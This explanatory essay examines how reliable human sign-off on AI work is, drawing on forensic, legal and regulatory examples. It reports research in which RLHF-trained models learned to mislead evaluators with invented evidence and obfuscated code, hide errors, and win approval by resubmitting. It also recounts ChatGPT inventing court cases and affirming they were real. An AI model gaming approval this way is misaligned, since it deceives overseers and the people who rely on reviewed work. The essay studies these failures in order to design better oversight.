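In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of AI outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. They then adjust the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method with major advances, such as models that follow instructions. It also cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report how well the people giving feedback agreed with one another.

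Training an AI to win approval can improve its work or teach it to hide its errors, and it rewards both equally. Suppose the retailer's AI sometimes mentions that its averages cover only 700 of the 2,000 customers. When the report includes that sentence, analysts notice the mistake and reject it. When the sentence is missing, they often approve the same report. An AI trained on their verdicts might learn to count all the customers, but it might also learn to leave out the sentence, even if nobody intended that.

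If the training raises the analyst's false approval rate from 20% to 50% and she still approves 95% of correct work, the likelihood ratio of her approval falls from 4.75 to 1.9. Her approval then raises the manager's confidence from 90% to 94.5%, instead of to 97.7%. A catch rate measured before the training would overstate the share of errors she now catches, even though she is as careful as ever.

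### Resubmitting until somebody approves

An AI can also win approval by trying again. Suppose it solves a hard task on only 2% of attempts and resubmits until the original analyst, who approves 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, approves. Out of 1,000 attempts, she would approve 19 of the 20 correct ones and 196 of the 980 wrong ones. She approves about one attempt in five, so the chance that she approves at least one of the first 20 is more than 99%. But only 19 of every 215 attempts she approves are correct, so the answer she finally approves is right about 9% of the time.

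Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, gives a general formula. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct, $\tau$ the share of correct answers the checker approves, and $f$ the false approval rate. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a correct, approved answer within $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad\text{where } s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the checker approves at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as the AI makes more attempts. The fraction in front is the share of approved answers that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. In 100 attempts, the AI would have an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but by then the analyst would almost certainly have approved a wrong one.

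The reviewer's approval is as strong evidence as usual. It multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 4.75, which raises the probability from 2% to about 9%. The manager overestimates this probability because he starts from the AI's general record. If he had known about the rejected attempts, he would have realised that this task was unusually hard for the AI.

Suppose 90% of the retailer's tasks are routine, and the AI gets 99% of those right on any attempt. The rest are hard, and it gets 2% of those right. Before any review, the manager should be about 89% confident that an answer is right.

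| What the manager learns | His confidence in the approved answer |
|---|---|
| The analyst approved the first attempt | 97.5% |
| The AI resubmitted until she approved, but he doesn't know how many times | 90.7% |
| She rejected four attempts and approved the fifth | about 9% |

A manager who sees only the final answer and the word "Approved" will assume that the first row applies. If the AI always resubmits, the second row applies, and approval adds very little evidence that the answer is correct because it was bound to come. These figures assume that the analyst judges every attempt afresh, but she might look harder at a fifth attempt. If she gave reasons for her rejections, the AI might correct the mistake, or it might only remove the signs of it that she had noticed.

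Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit when the checker was a set of software tests. They ran more thorough tests on AI-written programs that had passed a standard set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts at passing the standard tests. When the researchers penalized each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

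More checkers may add little here too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

Selection can also happen before the reviewer sees anything. Suppose the AI writes five drafts of an analysis, all of them wrong, and each independently has a 20% chance of getting past the analyst. If another model could predict her verdicts perfectly and choose which draft to send her, a wrong analysis would get through 67% of the time, the chance that she would approve at least one of the five. The likelihood ratio of her approval would fall to about 1.5. No real model predicts that well, but reward models are trained to predict people's verdicts. RLHF goes further and trains the AI itself to write drafts that are likely to be approved.

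### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured false approvals before and after training, using models that were small even for 2024. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests.

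For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated their general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after training | Highest possible likelihood ratio, before and after |
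|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

The last column is calculated as if evaluators approved every correct answer, so the true ratios were probably lower. Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase in false approvals can't have come from the trained model failing on different questions. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

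The evaluators spent no less time checking the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. But the trained model invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators tried. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

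A later examination of the code greatly weakens the case that ordinary training does this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model being trained saw a heavily shortened passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore make the model more persuasive but could hardly make it right more often.

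Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences version with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, the model learned little, so the full passages seem to explain most of the gain. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often face it too.

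The evaluators' false approvals show what can happen when the people or models giving the reward can't tell correct work from incorrect work, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens in a well-designed training process. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct in a control experiment, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. An AI trained on the approvals of analysts who see only two-page reports would be closer to the main experiment, because those analysts can't tell which reports left customers out.

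Newer studies have looked for side effects of training but have not measured false approvals. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language, including weasel words and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that AI judges, which developers often use in place of people, underrated expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose. Training on these judges' scores could therefore make a model's writing worse.

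A reviewer can sometimes spot a wrong answer by asking a model the same question several times and seeing whether its answers vary, but later training may also weaken this check. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested it on models with and without the later stages of training. Given one right and one wrong answer, the check picked out the wrong one 78% of the time for models without those stages, but only 51% of the time for models with them. Those stages include more than training on approval, so RLHF may not be the cause.

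### Training for work that is easier to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make people's verdicts on its work less reliable, even as the work improves. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on grade-school maths problems. It solved more problems, but its written solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

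Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions, so it learned to resist tricks that had worked before.

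In the main human experiment, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements. By the end of training, they could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before any of this training. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did from training on right answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

The method also needs problems with known answers and a suitably capable verifier. Training went badly when the verifier was either extremely small or as large as the model it checked. *Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise found that an AI verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on questions beyond its knowledge.

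Some of the legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) left one model to solve the problems and trained a second to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the older method. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a small model only for right answers made it harder for a checker to reach an answer from the model's reasoning on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding a reward for checkable reasoning fixed this without lowering accuracy.

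More capable models don't always explain themselves better. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of the reasoning of 12 stronger ones to see how much it helped them reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 ranked second to last in how much its reasoning helped. But the most helpful reasoning came from another of the most accurate models, so higher accuracy didn't always mean less helpful reasoning. The checkers in all three of these 2026 studies were AI models, so they don't establish that people would catch more errors.

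### Doesn't training on approval mostly improve the work?

Training or selecting the AI to win approval may well also reduce its errors, and the manager may then be better off even though his analyst's approval is worth less. If the likelihood ratio of her approval falls from 4.75 to 1.9, the work she approves is as reliable as before once the AI's error rate has fallen from 10% to about 4.3%, and more reliable if the error rate falls further. Her review then accounts for less of that reliability than it did before.

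However, too much training to win approval can make a model less accurate. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, much as RLHF rewards a model for a high score. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the model's solutions were correct. In most cases, retraining the verifier on these failures delayed the next drop in accuracy.

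A rising approval rate doesn't show whether the AI's work has improved or its errors have become harder to spot. Finding out requires comparing the AI's accuracy before and after training, using an answer key or another check that played no part in the training. It also requires measuring the reviewer's false approval rate for both versions, without telling her which version produced the work. This second comparison works best on tasks that both versions get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, because a better AI's remaining errors tend to come from harder tasks. Her approval rate for correct work matters too, since training could make everything the AI writes more persuasive. But if that rate rose from 95% to 99% while false approvals rose from 20% to 50%, the likelihood ratio would fall from almost 5 to about 2.

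Wen and colleagues measured both accuracy and false approvals, but their training process gave the model little chance to improve. Chandna and colleagues gave it that chance but measured only accuracy. Their result of 72% accuracy shows that the work got better, but people might still have found the errors in the other 28% more convincing than the model's earlier errors.

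## Does taking responsibility make a sign-off better evidence?

Holding the analyst responsible for the AI errors she approves is much simpler than measuring how many she approves, which takes an answer key and a lot of work. The retailer could have her sign each report with her full name and a statement that she takes responsibility for it. The manager would probably find that reassuring, and some philosophers would say it gives him a new reason to believe the report.

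These philosophers hold the assurance view of testimony. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), contrasts being told something with seeing it in a photograph. A photograph can be evidence even if nobody meant it to be. A person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and the listener can blame her if it is false. Moran thinks this responsibility is part of the listener's reason to believe her, so his view involves more than default trust in what people say.

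Jennifer Lackey objects in *Learning from Words* (2008) that an eavesdropper can learn just as much as the person addressed. Suppose a colleague overhears the analyst telling the manager that the report is right. She has promised him nothing, and he couldn't reasonably complain to her if the report proved wrong. Yet he seems to have as good a reason to believe it as the manager does. If so, the reason comes from her competence and honesty rather than from her assurance, which only the manager received.

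### Can an AI give its word?

Nobody can hold an AI to account in this way, and Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think this limits what we can learn from it. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something commits the speaker to its consequences and to defending it when challenged. Someone who says that an object is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave doesn't understand what he has said. Only an agent that others can hold responsible can make such commitments, and most writers on the question agree that machines are not agents of that kind. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that an AI's output is not an assertion, and that it gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it.

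That conclusion is too strong, as another of Brandom's examples shows. He imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the parrot is reliable. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, but accept that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs match the facts, and form beliefs on that basis. If the manager knows that 90% of the AI's past analyses were right, he can be 90% confident in the next one before anybody vouches for it.

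He still has nobody to question about it. Sparrow and Flenady point out that someone who vouches for a machine, but can only reply "the machine said so" when challenged, has excused herself without justifying the claim. She needs reasons to trust the machine, though she needn't be able to explain how it works inside. It may be enough that she has seen it work reliably and that her peers respect her judgement. But then, like the analyst who tested the AI on 50 old campaigns, she is vouching for the machine in general and not for the particular report.

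Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate category for what machines tell us. He finds three assumptions behind the refusal to call it testimony: a testifier must intend to testify, others must be able to judge the testifier as a rational and responsible agent, and they must be able to trust the testifier, not merely rely on it. He agrees that AI systems meet none of these requirements. An output can still count as "AI-testimony" if it expresses a proposition, if an AI generated and delivered it with no person directly involved, and if the listener experiences it much as they would a human's statement. A recorded railway announcement doesn't count, because no AI composed it. A text message from Freiman's brother that his phone reads aloud doesn't count either.

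The category describes how people learn from chatbots without treating chatbots as people, but it doesn't determine how far to believe a chatbot's output. Freiman traces responsibility for the truth of an output to the "many hands" of the people and organisations behind the system, and leaves open how they share it. His definition also fits an approved report awkwardly, because the AI wrote every word of the discount report but the analyst passed it to the manager.

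A forum essay by TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), is about people who pass on a language model's text as if they had written it. TsviBT wants anyone who asserts something to answer follow-up questions and to stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable that person is. Listeners also need to be able to trace a claim to its source. In one example, David thinks a group should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. If several analysts passed on the same AI's conclusions as their own, a manager could easily count one source as several, as David did.

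*LLM-generated text is not testimony* presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to post surprising AI text. If they haven't investigated it thoroughly, they don't know enough to post it, and if they have, they could write something better themselves. The second half doesn't hold for all AI work, since a mathematician who has checked a long AI-generated proof may have no better proof to offer. But the essay also argues that thinking harder about a text can't make it truer if you would keep it the same no matter what you thought, and this applies directly to sign-offs. Barnett makes this point about Chad.

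### A reason to believe, or someone to blame?

When a reviewer signs off on work, their responsibility for it might itself be a reason to think the work is correct, or it might be evidence only because people who expect blame check more carefully.

Suppose two analysts approve every report without reading it, and only one of them has signed a statement of responsibility. The reports they approve will be correct equally often, so a manager has no more reason to expect the next report to be correct if it comes from the analyst who signed.

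He may have more reason to act on it, though. Suppose that extending the discount offer would earn the retailer $10,000 if the report is right and lose it $100,000 if the report is wrong. At 90% confidence, the expected gain of $9,000 is smaller than the expected loss of $10,000, so he shouldn't extend the offer. If an outside reviewer has agreed to refund half of any loss, the expected loss falls to $5,000 and he should extend it, even though the report is still only 90% likely to be right.

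Defenders of the assurance view can reply that they never meant responsibility to work like evidence. If the manager's boss challenges him on why he believed the report, the analyst's signature allows him to refer the boss to her. That is useful in an organisation, but if she never checked the report, the boss will end up no more confident than the manager was.

The second idea is more promising. In the earlier example, a missed error cost the analyst $100, so a $20 check saved her only $8 on average and she didn't bother. If the retailer raised her share of the loss to $500, the check would save her $40. She would start checking, and her approval would become evidence that a report is right. This assumes that the retailer discovers every missed error. If it discovers only one in five, a missed error costs her $100 on average, so the check again saves her only $8 and she skips it. The retailer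 would probably never discover the mistake about the missing customers, so no penalty for it would worry her much.

### Do people check more when they have to answer for the result?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. The researchers led some of them to expect that they would have to justify their performance. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions.

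This is good evidence that accountability can improve checking, at least among people who otherwise had little at stake. It also suggests that employers should choose carefully what they hold reviewers accountable for. An analyst who has to justify how many reports she cleared this week has no similar reason to look for missing customers.

The results were less encouraging with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and their own, so the experiment may not have made them feel much more accountable. In a later analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and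 made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence because the analysis came afterward, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. A manager would also struggle to use the result, because he can see whether his analyst has signed a statement but not whether she feels bound by it.

Accountants have a definition that helps to explain what responsibility might change. In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. For a reviewer who reports errors by rejecting the work, this is her catch rate:

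$$P(\text{finds and reports the error})=P(\text{finds it})\times P(\text{reports it}\mid\text{finds it})$$

If the analyst finds 80% of errors but reports only three quarters of those she finds, her catch rate is 60%. Assuming she approves 95% of correct work, her approval raises the manager's confidence from 90% to about 95.5%.

DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more reason to report what they find, because a firm that hides a breach to keep one client risks losing many others if the truth comes out. An analyst who reports to a single manager has no other clients to lose, and if that manager is keen on the discount offer, she may find it easier to stay quiet.

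Responsibility can also make a reviewer more likely to find an error but less likely to report it. Suppose the analyst has approved 30 reports and then realises that the database has no rows for people who bought nothing. Reporting the problem would reveal that she may have approved many wrong analyses. Suppose heavier blame leads her to find 90% of errors instead of 80%, but to report only 50% of those she finds instead of 75%. Her catch rate then falls from 60% to 45%, even though she is checking more carefully. These figures are invented, and we can't estimate how likely this is from the accountability experiments, because their participants had no earlier approvals to protect.

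The definition also refers to the market's assessment, which can be wrong. For example, the manager may believe that signing a statement made his analyst more thorough when it only made her more anxious.

### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Lawyers face clear penalties for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis. Checking whether a cited case exists usually takes only a few minutes. If responsibility reliably led to checking, invented cases should be among the errors least likely to reach a court.

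In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the decisions it cited. In June 2023 the judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. LoDuca's signature made him responsible for the filing, but it wasn't good evidence that the decisions were real, because he was relying on Schwartz, who didn't know either.

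Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. He told the court he hadn't known it could invent cases. This helps explain why the threat of punishment didn't work on him. A penalty makes people check only if they think there may be an error, and someone who believes a tool never invents cases will see no point in checking for invented ones, however large the fine.

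Ignorance is a weaker explanation for later cases, because *Mata* made headlines around the world. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell apologised for a court filing that contained invented citations. It is one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it had more to lose from a careless signature than almost any other firm.

These cases show that lawyers may not check citations even when they are clearly responsible for them, checking is easy and a mistake would be severely embarrassing. Responsibility may still have some effect. Courts see the invented citations that lawyers missed, but nobody counts the ones that lawyers removed before filing, so we can't estimate how much a lawyer's signature raises the probability that a citation is real.

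### Blame without control

LoDuca could have looked up the cases, but some people who take the blame for an automated system's failure had no chance to check. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots had to take control of a confusing situation at short notice. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

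The retailer would put its analyst in this position if it gave her ten minutes, a two-page report and no access to the database, then disciplined her when the discount offer failed. Sparrow and Flenady worry about the injustice of holding people responsible for claims they could never have vouched for. Her signature would also be poor evidence. If her check can't catch an error, the manager learns nothing about that error from her approval, no matter how severe the penalty or how much she fears making a mistake.

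Fear may still change what she does, but not necessarily usefully. She might protect herself by rejecting more reports of every kind, which would make her approvals rarer but not necessarily better evidence. She might also spend her ten minutes checking the percentages, because errors in them are the ones somebody could later accuse her of missing.

If the retailer can blame the analyst for every failure, it also has less reason to give her the time and data she would need to prevent one.

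### Can the law make a review real?

The European Union's AI Act deals with some of these problems by setting conditions for the review itself. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

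Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

These conditions make a reviewer less likely to become a moral crumple zone, because someone with authority and an understanding of the system has at least some control. But they mostly describe what the reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and a reviewer who could override the AI may never do so.

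Knowing about automation bias also helps only partly. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that training people about it made them follow an automated aid's wrong instructions less often, but didn't reduce how often they missed problems the aid didn't flag. The missing customers are that kind of problem.

In the same experiment, two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. That matters for one of Article 14's stricter provisions. When an AI system identifies somebody remotely, for example by matching a face on camera, at least two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. People checking separately may well do better than a crew working together, but if two faces are hard to tell apart, both people could easily accept the same wrong match.

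Colorado's law on automated decisions covers AI systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring, housing and lending. Under rules that the state's attorney general adopted on November 19, 2026, an employer can't avoid the law just by saying that its AI only ranks candidates and a person makes the choice. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, which presumes that a score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process.

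The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the review. According to Staney, this includes showing that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time and the necessary authority and expertise. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate, and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to her decision, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer couldn't do so if she had simply hired the top name on the AI's list.

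The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) suggested another kind of evidence, an independent judgement that the decision-maker recorded before the AI's output became available. In the heart-sound experiment, such a record showed physicians replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

California has a similar test, but uses it to decide whether its rules apply. They apply only when a business uses an AI's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

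Colorado's presumption won't always match the facts. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, for example, saw the AI's ratings and mostly ignored them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow the presumption in its October draft. Placing the burden on the employer is still sensible, because the employer can keep records of its own reviews, while a rejected candidate has no way of knowing what the hiring manager read.

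The presumption determines only whether the law covers the AI system, not whether the decision was right. As Pilditch and colleagues' calculation showed, a reviewer whom the AI has influenced can still provide evidence.

Some of the rebuttal evidence is also easier to produce than a good review. Staney notes that employers can point to decisions that went against the AI's output, but an analyst who rejected reports according to her mood would also have made many such decisions. A careful review requires enough time and access to other information, but these do not guarantee one. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, some of the students who missed the final fault had called up every reading they needed.

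Colorado also lets people ask for a review of a decision that goes against them. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* says that under the August draft, the reviewer had to know the subject, have the power to overturn the decision, be independent where feasible, and work without help from such AI systems. The adopted rules keep the ban on AI help, according to Staney, and give the employer 45 days to finish the review. However, the right exists only where a review is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules specify when a company may decline. The right also helps correct only wrongful rejections, because an unqualified candidate whom the AI wrongly recommended has no reason to ask for a review.

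How much this changes reviewers' behaviour will depend on enforcement. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Staney reports that the rules aren't yet final and that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Companies will also have 60 days to correct a violation. Crenshaw quotes the state as planning to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", so an employer whose reviews are merely careless may expect little trouble.

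People affected by a decision learn something about its review from the notice they receive. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required employers and others to describe the role of any human reviewer, and offered sample wording. In one sample, a student learns that an automated system helped decide on a scholarship and that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student can't tell whether somebody reread the bank statements or only confirmed that the system had produced the figure in the letter. Another sample, about a tenant's security deposit, is more informative because it says that an employee reviews the system's inputs as well as its score.

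## How can a review be arranged and tested so that others can rely on it?

The student would learn more from the scholarship notice in Colorado's draft rules if it described the review, but this would help only if the review could have found a mistake. Forensic laboratories have worked on this problem for two decades, because someone can go to prison on the basis of one examiner's conclusion, which a colleague usually signs off.

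In March 2004 the FBI Laboratory decided that a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested him in May and held him for 14 days, until the Spanish police matched the print to somebody else. Three experienced FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert had all identified the print as Mayfield's.

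At that time, an FBI examiner could choose which colleague verified an identification, and the colleague knew the examiner's conclusion. If the colleague declined to confirm it, a supervisor could pick another one and leave no record of the refusal. Letting an AI resubmit its work until somebody approves it has the same effect. The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes a culture in which "to disagree was not an expected response".

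The watchdog nevertheless found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure for the error, partly because so many qualified people had agreed. Their agreement is a weak reason if they didn't judge the print separately. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's original report in 2006, an international panel thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later FBI examinations. The court's expert almost certainly knew that conclusion too, since it was the main reason for the arrest. But Mayfield's print had come from a computer search for the most similar prints in a huge database, so people who didn't know each other's conclusions might also have made the same mistake.

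### Verifying blind

The FBI now uses blind verification in the riskiest cases, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. A supervisor chooses the second examiner from a different team and hands over an unmarked photograph of the print. Some of the prints sent this way are ones the first examiner couldn't match or ruled out, so the second examiner can't assume each one is a match. Examiners told the watchdog that they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion.

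The laboratory also hides the computer's results by supplying photographs instead of screen images from the search. This seems wise. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the list of candidates from a fingerprint search, so a print's position meant nothing. Examiners still spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

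Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated how often a blind second examiner would catch one kind of error, ruling out a person whose print it really was. Their 72 examiners had made this error in 8.8% of the comparisons where the two prints did match. Seven months later, the researchers gave the examiners 226 of the comparisons they had got wrong, without saying so, and the examiners repeated the error in 30% of them. A different examiner would have repeated it in an estimated 19%. So a blind colleague would catch about 81% of these errors, compared with about 70% for the same examiner looking again months later.

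The 19% is still more than twice the 8.8%. The examiners in this study hadn't influenced each other, but their errors overlapped because some prints are harder than others and some examiners make more mistakes. Blind verification prevents shared errors caused by influence, but not those with other causes. It would still be very useful. If a second examiner had blindly verified every decision to rule somebody out, about 1.7% of true matches would have been wrongly ruled out by both examiners.

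False identifications like Mayfield's were much rarer. Five of the 169 examiners in the original test made six of them, and no two examiners made the same error. It therefore seems more likely that the examiners who agreed about Mayfield were influenced than that they made the same mistake by coincidence. But six errors is a small sample, and his print may have been unusually similar to the true source's.

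The only study of verification in firearms examination compared blind and non-blind verifiers. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that the odds of disagreeing with the first examiner were five times higher when the verifier was blind. For example, if non-blind verifiers disagreed with 2% of conclusions, blind ones would disagree with about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. The study used real cases, where nobody knew the right answer, so we can't tell how many of the extra disagreements caught an error and how many were new mistakes.

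In non-blind verification, a reviewer who has read the first person's reasons can still find a flaw in them. But the process gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently, and Scurich and Albright call it "worse than ineffective" for that reason. They have no measurement, however, showing that non-blind verifiers catch nothing.

Blind verification also can't give reviewers a skill they lack. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) tested another kind of blinding, in which scientists interpreting evidence for a trial didn't know which side had hired them. This blinding showed no advantage. The question required Bayesian reasoning, and 88% of the answers scientists gave without help were wrong. A separate panel of 12 scientists exchanged their arguments anonymously, and all of them had the right answer after two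 rounds.

The main drawback of blind verification is the time it takes, since the verifier has to repeat the whole examination. The FBI therefore uses it mainly in cases where an investigation depends on a single print. The retailer could likewise reserve it for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as extending the discount offer to every customer. A second analyst would then work out the answer from the database without seeing the AI's report.

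### What happens to the first judgement?

A cheaper arrangement uses one reviewer, who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 199 people, along with two other designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. One made them wait for the advice, and the other showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the AI's suggestion and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. If a company lets its reviewers choose their own software, they may well choose the design that protects them least from following wrong advice.

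In the heart-sound trial, judging first didn't help, because the physicians were free to abandon their own correct answers. Suppose the retailer's analyst, working alone, reaches the same conclusion as the AI on 85% of its correct analyses and 20% of its wrong ones. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4.25 and raises the manager's confidence from 90% to about 97.5%. She then reads the AI's report, and when they disagree, she switches to the AI's conclusion half the time, whether or not it is correct. She now approves 92.5% of the correct analyses and 60% of the wrong ones. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and her approval raises the manager's confidence from 90% to only 93.3%.

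The retailer can keep the higher figure by storing her first answer where she can't change it and treating only agreement at that stage as approval. It would then have to settle 215 disagreements in every 1,000 analyses, and the AI would be right in 135 of them. The watchdog worried that when two FBI examiners discussed a disagreement, one might be "talked into" agreeing, and recommended giving the case to new examiners. The FBI kept the discussions but requires blind verification of any identification that results from one.

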